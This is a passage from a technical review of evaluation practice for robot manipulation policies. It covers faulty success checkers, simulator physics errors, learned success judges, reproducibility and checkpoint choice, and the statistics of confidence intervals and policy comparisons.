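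In 14 of the 79, the agent opened a drawer 62 to 136 mm, short of the required 140 mm. In LIBERO's human demonstrations for that task, the drawer ends at a median of 156 mm, so a policy trained on them learns to pull it nearly all the way. In seven others, the agent laid a wine bottle along the slope of a rack so that it would not roll, but the checker required the bottle's base to be in a 22 mm band at the foot. Checkers like these partly measure how closely a policy imitates the demonstrations. The study covers only failures, so it does not show how often the agent benefited from phantom successes.

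Auditors can also disagree about what an instruction requires. In RoboTwin's "adjust bottle" task, Song and colleagues fault the checker for not testing the bottle's orientation, while Chen and colleagues fault it for restricting which side of the table the bottle can end up on. Both can be right, since a checker can omit a required condition and add an unnecessary one. But each judgement depends on how the auditors read the instruction, and a benchmark with many wordings per task gives them many instructions to interpret.

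### When the checker is right and the physics is wrong

A correct rule can still produce misleading scores if the simulator moves objects unrealistically. Chen and colleagues found that RoboTwin's code gives movable objects a default mass of 10 g in more than 60% of the places where it creates them. When they raised the fan's mass from 10 g to 600 g in the "place fan" task, the success rate of the fastest version of the policy fell from 61% to 33%, while the original's fell only from 40% to 38%, which put the original ahead. A grasp near the edge can hold a 10 g fan but lets a 600 g one slip.

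LIBERO has the same problem. Its simulator gives a mug a mass of 31 g. With a more realistic 300 g, the success rate for putting the mug in the microwave and closing the door fell from 94% to 60%. Part of that drop is probably due to the change itself, because the policy had trained with light objects. When Chen and colleagues trained the original policy on demonstrations with the heavier fan, its success rate recovered from 38% to 53%.

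The simulation of contact can also go wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a RoboTwin trial in which LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine immediately miscalculates that the can overlaps the basket wall by about 2 cm and pushes the two apart, so the can flies out at 22 metres per second. The checker then correctly reports that the can is not in the basket.

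Forty of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five container tasks included a physics error of this kind. After Zhou and colleagues changed one threshold in the engine's collision detection, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, up from 89. Rewriting the checker would not have helped, so designers need to examine failed trials for physics errors as well as rule errors.

### Partial credit and learned judges

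Under a yes-or-no rule, a policy that grasps a bottle and drops it scores zero, the same as one that never reaches the bottle. Some benchmarks, such as VLABench, therefore divide a task into stages and award partial credit. RoboDojo reports a stage score alongside its success rate.

Each stage needs its own rule, which can have any of the faults above, and the designer also has to choose how much each stage is worth. Stage scores help explain a success rate but are a poor substitute for it, because policies with different success rates can get the same stage score. If grasping and placing earn half a point each, a policy that always grasps the bottle but never places it averages 50%, and so does a policy that completes half its trials and does nothing in the rest. The first policy's success rate is 0% and the second's is 50%.

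Scores for movement quality raise a similar problem. Chen and colleagues tried a score that ranks the four versions of the policy by how smoothly they act and gives failed trials no points. With this score, the original policy went from five points behind a faster version to 16.6 points ahead on one task. But the points depend on rank, so adding a fifth policy could change the other four scores.

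Other methods use a neural network to estimate from video how much of a task the robot has completed. Their error rates are hard to find. Wan and colleagues' OpenGVL benchmark compares the estimates with the true order of the video frames. This can test whether estimated progress rises during a trial, but not whether a robot estimated to be 60% done really is.

There is better evidence on vision-language models as judges of success. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if recorded attempts had succeeded. The 2,197 attempts came from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise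 contact.

Let *p* be a policy's true success rate, *a* the share of successes the judge accepts and *b* the share of failures it rejects. The measured rate is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). If *a* and *b* are both 0.77, a policy with a true success rate of 95% scores about 74%. The measured gap between two policies is the true gap multiplied by *a* + *b* − 1, here 0.54, so a true lead of ten points is measured as 5.4 points. This assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for both policies, which may not be true.

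Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the judges are biased towards "success" when the evidence is unclear. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's written reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl, which was empty.

Five models trained to detect robot failures all scored below the general models they were built from, some only slightly. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its own test were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. In one FailBench subset, it labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures.

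Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised the best model's average by 2.3 points, and by 10.7 points on SimplerEnv, where the objects are small in the picture. Newer models may do better than those tested. The reference labels for the two simulated sources came from the simulators' own checkers, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes on those sources may be checker errors.

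In simulation, hand-written rules still look more accurate than model judges. When Song and colleagues repaired the rules in RoboTwin and RoboCasa365, at most 6.1% of any policy's verdicts changed, far fewer than a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 would get wrong. SimAudit suggests that these models are more useful for finding suspicious cases for people to check.

### A procedure for writing and testing a checker

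Song and colleagues repair a checker's measurements first, then its conditions, then its timing. The same order works for writing a new checker, such as one for the mug-on-plate task in the previous section's ten-task design.

1. **Measure the physical state.** The checker should read the forces on the mug. The gripper has let go when its fingers exert no force on the mug, whatever the last command was. The mug is on the plate when it presses on the plate and on nothing else. Realistic masses matter here, since they determine these forces.

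2. **Match the instruction.** For every condition, the designer should be able to point to the words that require it. "Put the mug on the plate" says nothing about the centre of the plate or the direction of the handle, so the checker should not test them. If the mug has to stand upright, the designer can either add "upright" to the instruction or accept a mug on its side. A model can draft the checker, but a person should compare it with the instruction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of coding agents for robots, points out that when one model writes both a program and its check, the two can agree and both misread the task.

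3. **Require the state to last.** Song and colleagues count a success only after the conditions have held for one second, which is 20 control steps in this design. A mug that reaches the plate after 14.5 seconds would then run into the 15-second limit. The simulation should run for one more second with the arm still, or the rule will shorten the time limit.

4. **Test incomplete attempts and valid alternatives.** The designer creates states such as those below, runs the checker on each, and reruns the whole set after every change to the code.

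| State | Correct verdict | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper holds the mug above the plate and has just received the open command | Failure | Proxy signal |
| Mug stands on the table and touches the plate's rim | Failure | Loose geometry |
| Mug lands on the plate and rolls off | Failure | Transient success |
| Bowl stands on the plate and the mug has not moved | Failure | Missing condition |
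| Mug stands near the plate's edge with its handle pointing backwards | Success | Unstated requirement |
| Robot has pushed the plate 10 cm, and the mug stands on it | Success | Target position fixed at the start |

The demonstrations belong in this set too. Song and colleagues ran their repaired checkers on 1,233 expert trials as well as on the states that had revealed the defects.

When a success condition needs a tolerance, the designer can record the smallest tolerance at which each trial would have passed and publish success rates for several values. Chen and colleagues did this for RoboTwin's "scan object" task. With a tolerance of 25 mm, the original policy had a success rate of 31%, compared with 36% for one of the faster versions. At 50 mm, the original policy had the higher rate, 58% compared with 50%. If the ranking reverses within a reasonable range of tolerances, the comparison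 does not support a claim about which policy is better.

The last step is to estimate the checker's error rate on real policies. Somebody who has not seen the code can watch 50 accepted and 50 rejected trials and judge each against the instruction. Suppose three accepted trials are phantom successes and one rejected trial is a silent failure. If the policy's reported score is 80%, the corrected estimate is 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.02, or 75.6%. Samples this small give only rough rates, but they can expose a badly broken rule. If the 50 accepted trials are spread evenly over ten tasks, each task has five, and in a task like "click bell" about four of X-VLA's five would be phantom successes.

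## Running the trials and stating the uncertainty

Two laboratories that test the same policy on the same benchmark rarely get the same success rate. Part of the gap is due to chance, and a confidence interval shows how much variation to expect from that. The rest comes from differences in how the laboratories ran their trials, which the interval doesn't account for.

### The same policy on a different machine

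In the LIBERO-Goal trial described earlier, changing the CPU alone altered the checker's output. Such differences can start when two processors round the same sum differently in the last digits. These rounding differences hardly matter while the arm moves through empty space, but contact magnifies them, because a finger that touches a bowl slightly earlier can push the bowl instead of gripping it.

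Jiang and colleagues made similar comparisons on four benchmarks, changing either the CPU or the GPU.

| Benchmark and policy | Different CPU, same GPU | Different GPU, same CPU |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | Simulator state differed in all ten tasks, images and actions in five | Actions differed from step 10, and later the checker's output |
| CALVIN, GR-1 | All 50 chains identical | Actions differed from step 0 |
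| SimplerEnv, CogACT | Actions differed from step 0, the checker's output at step 38 | Actions differed from step 0, but both trials failed |
| RoboCasa, StarVLA | Actions differed from step 4, the checker's output at step 19 | Actions differed from the first steps, the checker's output at step 18 |

A rerun on other hardware therefore can't be expected to match the original exactly. Jiang and colleagues list four possible targets for a rerun: identical numbers at every step, the same outcome in each trial, the same overall score, or a score that differs from the original by no more than chance can explain under the same documented protocol. They adopt the last. If a policy's true success rate is 80%, two independent runs of 500 trials will differ by more than five percentage points about one time in twenty, so a rerun at 77% is consistent with a published 80%.

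Software versions can cause much larger differences. Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 on a LIBERO task that involves picking up a bowl. It succeeded in 62% of trials with version 3.8.1 of the MuJoCo simulator and 88% with version 3.3.2, which renders the scene differently. Running more trials would not have removed this difference, because the version affects every trial in the same way.

### Trials that do not replay

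A seed is a number that starts a program's random generator, and the same seed should produce the same random choices. Chen and colleagues found several benchmarks where it does not. In RoboTwin the seed fixes the scene but not the instruction, so when "handover block" is rerun, the instruction for a trial can change from the whole handover to only a grasp. VLABench never passes the seed to its scene generator. LIBERO-Plus, a variant of LIBERO with altered scenes and wording, can shuffle its tasks before it sets the seed.

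The clutter in RoboTwin shifts because of a small programming error. The code changes the limits on where clutter may stand during each trial and doesn't restore them, so the shifts add up. Splitting 100 trials across four processes therefore produces different scenes from running them in a single process. Chen and colleagues fixed this by starting every trial from a fresh copy of the limits. For RoboCasa, they added a separate seed for each trial and saved the checker's target positions along with the scene.

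Two simple checks find most of these faults. The researcher can run trial 37 alone and again after 36 others, then compare the instruction, the first image and the checker's targets. They can also run the checker before the arm moves to find trials that start with the goal already met, as some do in RoboCasa. π0.5 scored 20% on the "ArrangeDrinkware" task before Chen and colleagues redrew those trials, and 0% afterwards.

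### Choosing the checkpoint

LIBERO has no separate set of trials for choosing among checkpoints, so developers can pick the one that scores best on the test itself. When Jiang and colleagues did this with their own small policy, the best checkpoint scored higher than the last one on Goal (98.8% against 94.8%) and Long (92.4% against 88.0%), but the gap was less than one percentage point on Spatial and Object.

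Picking the checkpoint with the best score raises the reported success rate even if all the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 95%, and each gets 500 trials. A score will typically differ from the true rate by about one point, and the highest of ten independent scores will average about 96.5%. The effect is much larger with few trials. If five checkpoints have a true rate of 70% and each gets 20 trials on a real robot, the best score will average more than 80%. The inflation is smaller when the checkpoints tend to succeed and fail on the same starting states.

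The gaps of about four points on Goal and Long are larger than chance alone would usually produce, so some checkpoints were probably better than others. Choosing a better checkpoint is legitimate, but the score used to choose it is still biased upwards. To avoid this bias, a developer can commit to the last checkpoint in advance, or choose a checkpoint on one set of trials and report its score on another. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), for example, tracks progress with the trials that the policy collects during training, then runs a separate evaluation of 32 trials per task after training ends.

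### Running trials on a real robot

Physical trials add sources of error that a simulator avoids. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend four practices:

1. **Write the success criteria first.** The person who designed the task writes them and someone else scores the trials, which exposes gaps in the wording. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one a success.
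2. **Match the starting conditions.** The operator lays a stored image over the live camera view and moves the objects until the two agree. In a shirt-folding test, two policies always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so the mix of arrangements largely determined the score.
3. **Interleave the policies and hide which one is running.** Changes in lighting then affect all of them, and the scorer cannot favour one.
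4. **Keep the same scorers throughout.** They should not be the people who recorded the demonstrations, who know which set-ups suit the robot.

Matched starting conditions also help to reveal changes in the laboratory. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after somebody reorganised the room, it failed all eight trials from the same starting arrangements. A policy with a true success rate of 65% has only about a 1 in 4,400 chance of failing eight trials in a row, so something in the room had almost certainly affected it.

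Where equipment is placed can matter just as much. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, tested four VLAs at moving objects between two bins. One of them, GR00T, completed 57.8% of the work when the outside camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the table, but 35.6% when they were on opposite sides and the source bin partly blocked the camera's view. Arkhangelskiy thinks the most valuable precaution is blind, randomised rotation of the policies within one session.

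### What to record

Jiang et al., Chen et al. and Kress-Gazit et al. all ask for more detail than most papers give. The table combines their advice with the faults described so far.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint, and the rule for choosing it | Readers can tell a best-of-ten score from a fixed choice |
| Exact revision of the benchmark code; versions of the simulator, PyTorch and GPU driver | A version change can move a task's score by 26 points |
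| CPU and GPU model | Helps to explain why single trials end differently elsewhere |
| Seed, starting state and checker targets for each trial | Others can rebuild the same scene and judge it the same way |
| Instruction that the policy received | The seed may not determine it |
| Image resizing, scaling of inputs and outputs, and actions executed per view | These change the score even though the weights stay the same |
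| Success criteria, and the starting conditions compared with those in training | Shows which ability the trials test |
| Outcome and length of every trial, by task | Allows intervals, per-task rates and paired comparisons |
| Trials that crashed, and any reruns | Dropping them inflates the score if crashes are more common in failing trials |

Recording video is useful but slows down the trials. Chen and colleagues found that it raised the time per trial from 86 to 160 seconds on one GPU. They logged the positions of the gripper and objects instead and watched videos of only the suspicious trials.

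### From a count to an interval

Suppose a policy succeeds with the same probability *p* in every trial, and no trial affects another. The number of successes *k* in *n* trials then follows the binomial distribution:

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials succeed. A policy with *p* = 0.8 gets exactly eight successes in ten trials only 30% of the time, and six or fewer 12% of the time.

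If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, one trial has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true success rate. Variances of independent trials add, so the number of successes *k* in *n* trials has variance *np*(1 − *p*), and the measured rate *k*/*n* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, a typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. At *p* = 0.8, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points for 10 trials, 5.7 for 50 and 1.8 for 500. Halving it takes four times as many trials.

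With enough trials, the measured rate *p̂* falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. The simplest interval is therefore *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which uses *p̂* in place of the unknown *p*. This interval works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. For 8 successes in 10 trials, its upper limit is 105%. For 24 successes in 24 trials, it has zero width, even though 24 trials can't prove that the policy never fails.

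The Wilson interval avoids both problems by keeping the unknown *p* in the standard error. It contains every *p* for which (*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with *z* = 1.96. Solving this quadratic for *p* gives the two limits:

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 8 successes in 10 trials, *z*²/(2*n*) is 0.192 and *z*²/*n* is 0.384. The square root is √(0.016 + 0.0096) = 0.16, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.314. The limits are (0.992 ± 0.314)/1.384, or 49% and 94%.

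| Successes | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76–83% |
| 24 of 24 | 100% | 86–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 1,978 of 2,000 | 98.9% | 98.3–99.3% |

The fourth row is a real result, in which one of the small policies that Jiang and colleagues trained next to SimplerEnv's test grid stacked the blocks in all 24 trials. When every trial succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which here is 24/27.84. The last row is the *E0.5* result on LIBERO.

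If many laboratories each computed a 95% interval from their own trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Jiang and colleagues' rerun of LIBERO with newly drawn starting states offers a small check. One of their three VLAs succeeded in 1,956 of the 2,000 official trials, which gives an interval of 97.1% to 98.4%, and scored 97.2% over 10,000 new trials. The other two VLAs' new scores also fell within the intervals from their official trials.

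Other methods give similar answers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the lower limit for 20 successes in 20 trials at 83.2%, compared with 83.9% from the Wilson formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues illustrate a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the trial results. For 8 successes in 10 trials, it gives a range of 48% to 94%.

The width of a confidence interval depends much more on the number of trials than on the method used to calculate it, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask for counts as well as percentages. One of their policies succeeded in 15 of 18 pancake trials, or 83%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 94%. The same percentage from 5 of 6 trials would give 44% to 97%, and from 150 of 180 it would give 77% to 88%.

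The formula also gives the number of trials a test needs. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task for claims about single tasks, which gives about ±10 points near a 50% success rate and ±6 near 90%. *RoboLab* itself runs ten trials per task, which gives ±30 and ±19. Reaching ±5 points at a 70% success rate takes about 320 trials. Arkhangelskiy puts it at about 380, but that is the number for a 50% rate.

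### Lower bounds on a policy's success rate

Someone deciding whether to use a robot may only need to know that its success rate is above some minimum. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) computes a lower bound for this purpose. The standard lower bound, called Clopper–Pearson, is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. Because successes come in whole numbers, the method cannot match a 5% error rate exactly, so it gives a cautious bound.

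Vincent and colleagues remove the excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. They then solve for the success rate at which a total at least this high has a 5% chance. The bound holds exactly 95% of the time, and no other bound with that guarantee lies closer to the true rate on average. But because the added number is random, two people with the same data can get different bounds. For 38 successes in 50 trials, the bound can fall anywhere from about 64% to 66%.

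In their hardware test, a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup had to do so with other objects on the table. With no other red object in view, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5%. Someone who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy in the first setting but not in the second.

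Users can also choose the number of trials in advance with this method. They set a confidence level and how far the bound may fall below the true rate on average, and the software returns the smallest sufficient number. With 50 trials at 95% confidence, the average shortfall is at most 11.8 percentage points. Vincent and colleagues tested the guarantee on five simulated tasks, computing 100 bounds per task, each from 40 trials. Depending on the task, 90 to 97 of the 100 bounds were below the true rate, close to the expected 95.

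### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and have the same probability of success. Vincent and colleagues describe continuing until enough trials have succeeded and testing while the light changes at sunset as two common ways to break this assumption. They advise deciding before the first trial how many trials to run and how to choose the starting conditions.

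A trial can also contain several attempts that affect one another. In a CALVIN chain, a block that rolls away during the second task can spoil the third, so the 1,000 chains are 1,000 independent observations, however many tasks the policy attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated factory jobs follow one another without a reset, notes that treating each job as independent would understate the uncertainty. Arkhangelskiy's robots move many objects in each trial, so he computes his intervals by resampling whole trials.

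Repeating trials from the same starting state can also make a success rate look more certain than it is. Jiang and colleagues ran each of SimplerEnv's 24 block-stacking starts 12 times, and X-VLA succeeded in 172 of the 288 trials, or 59.7%. Treating every trial as independent gives an interval of 54% to 65%. But if a given start nearly always led to the same outcome, the repeats would add almost no evidence about other starting positions, and the interval would be closer to the 40% to 77% expected from 24 trials. Jiang and colleagues point out that their published intervals ignore this repetition.

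### One average over many tasks

A score of 400 out of 500 over ten tasks could come from 40 successes in 50 trials on every task, or from 50 in 50 on eight tasks and none on the other two. The binomial interval is 76% to 83% in both cases, although the two policies are very different.

For a fixed list of *T* tasks with *n* trials each, the standard error of the average success rate is (1/*T*) √(Σ *p̂ₜ*(1 − *p̂ₜ*)/*n*), where *p̂ₜ* is the success rate on task *t*. This gives 1.8 points for the first policy and zero for the second, so the second looks perfectly predictable on these ten tasks. Its standard error is zero for the same reason that the interval for 24 of 24 has zero width. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, reports intervals this way for a fixed set of tasks, with 100 trials per task.

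If the ten tasks are meant to represent a wider family, the uncertainty depends on how much scores vary between tasks. The second policy's task scores have a standard deviation of 42 points, so the standard error of their average is about 13 points. Its 80% average is a poor predictor of its score on an eleventh task.

*HandsOn* (2026) reports both kinds of interval. It tests dexterous policies on 66 simulated tasks with ten trials each, and one result is 29 successes in 660 trials. The first interval keeps the list of tasks fixed and repeatedly redraws ten outcomes per task from that task's measured success rate. The second, reported for a suite of 50 tasks, also redraws the tasks. Both are likely to be too narrow here because at least 37 tasks had no successes. A task with 0 of 10 always gets zero when redrawn, even though its true success rate could be as high as 28%.

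Per-task results are noisy, but they can reveal real weaknesses. *E0.5* reports 45 successes in 50 trials on its wine-bottle task, which gives an interval of 79% to 96%. The average success rate across the suite's ten tasks is 98.6%. If every task had that true rate, the chance of any of them scoring 45 or lower would be under 1%. The bottle task is therefore almost certainly harder for this policy than the average task.

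Even a large benchmark gives an uncertain total when it runs few trials per task. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports an average score of 34.59 out of 100 over 50 trials on each of 54 task variants. The researchers then drew smaller samples from these 2,700 trials. With six trials per variant, or 324 in all, 95% of the sampled scores fell between 30.65 and 38.51. The first six recorded trials of each variant gave a score of 36.55, about two points above the full average.

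### What training seeds add

Training a policy also involves chance, for example in the network's initial weights and the order of the data. A second run with a different seed produces a different policy with its own true success rate. Trials on one checkpoint measure only that policy's success rate, but a paper's claim is usually about the training method.

Suppose the true success rates of policies trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of *s*. If *m* policies get *n* trials each, the variance of their average score is *s*²/*m* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*mn*), where *p* is the success rate. More trials per policy shrink only the second term. If *s* is 4 points and *p* is 0.8, 500 trials on one policy give a standard error of 4.4 points for the method. Running 1,500 trials on that policy lowers it only to 4.1. Splitting the 1,500 trials evenly among three policies lowers it to 2.5.

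Three seeds are too few to measure the spread well. If the three policies score 76%, 80% and 84%, the usual 95% confidence interval for the method's mean, which allows for the small sample, runs from 70% to 90%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, therefore suggests reporting the range over three seeds and saying that it is not a confidence interval. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* does report 95% intervals from three seeds, by resampling the results. This is better than reporting one run, but intervals resampled from so few runs tend to be too narrow.

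Papers also use "seed" for the number that controls the test scenes. Running three evaluation seeds on one checkpoint only adds trials, so readers have to check whether the researchers trained the policy three times or trained it once and tested it three times.

### How many trials papers run

Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers on real-robot policies from 2023 to 2025, including those on OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1. Most used 10 to 20 trials per task and method, and none reported confidence intervals. He contrasts them with *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), in which a Toyota Research Institute team ran 50 real or 200 simulated trials for each task, policy and condition, and plotted the uncertainty of every success rate. At a success rate near 50%, these trial counts give an uncertainty of about ±13 points on the real robot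 and ±7 in simulation. The team states that its estimates cover single checkpoints and leave out the randomness of training.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* covers a larger sample, 113 papers on methods for robot hands. Of these, 89 include a real-robot experiment, and 19 of those 89 do not report the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number per task or condition, the most common is 10 and the median is 15. About two thirds of papers since 2025 state a trial count, up from three fifths of earlier papers, but the counts have not grown.

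Some recent papers print intervals, and these show how little ten trials can establish. *HAF-VLA* (2026), on humanoid robots, gives a Wilson interval for every success rate. For a baseline that succeeded once in ten trials, the interval is 2% to 40%. *RoboPSer* (2026), on pen spinning, reports Wilson intervals from 10 to 50 real trials, but with only one training run per configuration. An independent rater rescored 250 of its trials from video and agreed with every original verdict, so human scoring can be consistent when the criteria are clear. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), each of the ten trials behind a success rate is a separate training run, so the intervals include random variation between training runs. The paper lists the interval for every number of successes from 0 to 10 in one small table.

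*NoTVLA* (2025) omits intervals to keep its tables compact but states its trial counts: 100 per task in most simulated tests and 20 on the real robot. Readers can use these counts to compute the intervals themselves. When a paper gives only a percentage, readers can sometimes work out the minimum number of trials. An unrounded score of 85%, for example, requires at least 20 trials (17 successes).

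## Deciding whether one policy beats another

Suppose policy A succeeds in 485 of 500 trials on a LIBERO suite (97%) and policy B in 490 (98%). Chance often produces a five-trial lead between equally good policies, so B may not be better than A, even if the paper introducing B presents its score as a new record.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Both measured success rates vary by chance, and when the trials are independent, the variances of the two rates add. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the true success rates of A and B, and each policy gets *n* trials, the standard error of the difference is

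√([*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)]/*n*)

If policy A succeeds in 97% of 500 trials and policy B in 98% of another 500, the standard error of the difference is √((0.0291 + 0.0196)/500) = 0.0099, about the same as B's one-percentage-point lead. If the policies were equally good, B would lead by at least this much in about 16% of experiments.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive, which here means declaring B better when it is not. In a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence in B's favour, they declare B better if its observed lead exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The test's power is the probability of declaring B better when it really is better by a given amount. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

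These two choices determine the number of trials. If B's true lead is Δ, its measured lead will be above Δ minus 0.842 standard errors in 80% of experiments. For that value to clear the bar, Δ must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.487² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)]/Δ²

With a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, detecting the difference between success rates of 97% and 98% takes about 3,000 trials per policy (6.18 × 0.0487/0.01²). Detecting the difference between 80% and 90% takes about 155 (6.18 × 0.25/0.1²).

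| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 62 |
| 80% and 90% | 155 |
| 50% and 60% | 300 |
| 95% and 98% | 460 |
| 80% and 85% | 710 |
| 97% and 98% | 3,000 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 3,700 |

Halving the gap between two policies' success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. With only 500 trials per policy, a true improvement from 97% to 98% passes the test about 26% of the time. B's measured lead must exceed 1.6 points to pass, so any experiment that detects this one-point improvement also overstates it by more than half.

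Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is not a substitute for a statistical test, as the Toyota Research Institute team points out in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. With 500 trials per policy, the 95% Wilson intervals for success rates of 80% and 85% are 76–83% and 82–88%. They overlap, but the difference between the two rates is 2.1 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level.

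### Comparing outcomes trial by trial

If both policies start from the same 500 states, researchers can compare them one trial at a time. Only the trials that one policy passes and the other fails give evidence about which is better. In the LIBERO example, A failed 15 times and B failed 10 times. The table shows three ways those failures could overlap.

| States where both fail | Only B succeeds | Only A succeeds | B's lead in standard errors | Chance of a split this favourable to B if the policies are equal |
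|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 3% |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 1.4 | 13% |
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 1.0 | 21% |

The last column is calculated by treating each disagreement as a coin toss, because equally good policies are equally likely to win one. The probability of five heads in five tosses is 1 in 32. All three rows have the same published scores, 97% and 98%, but the difference is significant only in the top row.

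Outcomes are often correlated because some starting states are hard for any policy, such as those with a bowl near the edge of the arm's reach. If *d* is the share of trials in which the two outcomes differ, a paired comparison needs about 6.18 × (*d* − Δ²)/Δ² trials. For success rates of 97% and 98%, independent outcomes give *d* = 4.9% and the same 3,000 trials as before. The number falls to about 1,200 if B alone succeeds in 1.5% of trials and A alone in 0.5%, and to about 610 if B succeeds in every trial where A does.

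A reader who sees only the two averages cannot tell which of these cases applies. Researchers therefore need to publish the outcome of every trial, with its task and starting state. LIBERO's stored starting states make it easy to pair a new policy's trials with results from years earlier. For RoboTwin and RoboCasa, researchers first have to save the generated scenes.

### What published averages can prove

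Most papers report only an average. Jiang and colleagues therefore worked out what two averages can establish without the trial results. They use a paired test that allows for separate tasks:

*Z* = *L*/√(*Q* × *S*/(*S* − 1)), where *Q* = Σ(*sₜ* − *dₜ*²/*S*)

*L* is B's total lead in successes, and *S* is the number of trials per task. On task *t*, *sₜ* is the number of trials in which the two policies' outcomes differ, and *dₜ* is B's lead in successes. The researcher declares B better if *Z* exceeds 1.645.

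The averages determine *L* but not *Q*. Jiang and colleagues compute the smallest and largest *Q* that any set of trial results with those averages could produce. If *Z* is at most 1.645 even with the smallest *Q*, the gap cannot be significant. If *Z* exceeds 1.645 even with the largest *Q*, the gap is provably significant. Otherwise, the averages are not enough to determine whether the gap is significant.

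For a small lead of *L* successes, *Q* is smallest when every disagreement favours B and all of them fall in one task, which gives *L* − *L*²/*S*. With ten tasks and *S* = 50 trials each, a lead of two successes gives *Q* = 1.92 and *Z* = 1.43, and a lead of three gives *Q* = 2.82 and *Z* = 1.77. A lead of fewer than three successes in 500 trials (0.6 percentage points) therefore cannot be significant.

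The bound favours the new policy because its formula relies on a large-sample approximation. If the two policies were equally good, three disagreements would all favour B one time in eight. An exact test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, needs at least five disagreements, all in B's favour, so the minimum lead under that test is a full percentage point.

Applied to policy A's 97%, the method gives three ranges for B's score on the same 500 trials:

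| B's score | Verdict from the averages alone |
|---|---|
| 97.2% or 97.4% | Cannot be significant |
| 97.6% to 98.4% | Depends on the unpublished trial results |
| 98.6% or more | Provably significant |

If A scored 80%, B would need 84.6% for a provable gain. With more failures, the two policies can disagree more often, so the largest possible *Q* is higher.

Jiang and colleagues then applied these bounds to published claims of a new best score. They compared each new score with the previous best reported in the same paper, which is not always the highest earlier score.

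| Benchmark | Claims that are provably significant |
|---|---|
| LIBERO (three suites) | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The other 80% of LIBERO claims could still be true. Many might prove significant if the authors published their trial results, and a real improvement can fall short of significance in a test this small. But readers cannot rule out chance from the published evidence. The differences between benchmarks are also weak evidence of how careful their users are. RoboCasa and RoboTwin have fewer published results, so successive records are further apart and easier to distinguish from chance.

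A statistically significant gap can still be misleading. The test accounts only for chance variation in the trials, not for the advantage of picking the best checkpoint or training with a lucky seed. Also, if all 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 had tested policies no better than their predecessors, about four would still have passed a 5% test by chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks state how large a gap counts as an improvement and require the outcome of every trial to be reported.

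### Why repeated looks cause false positives

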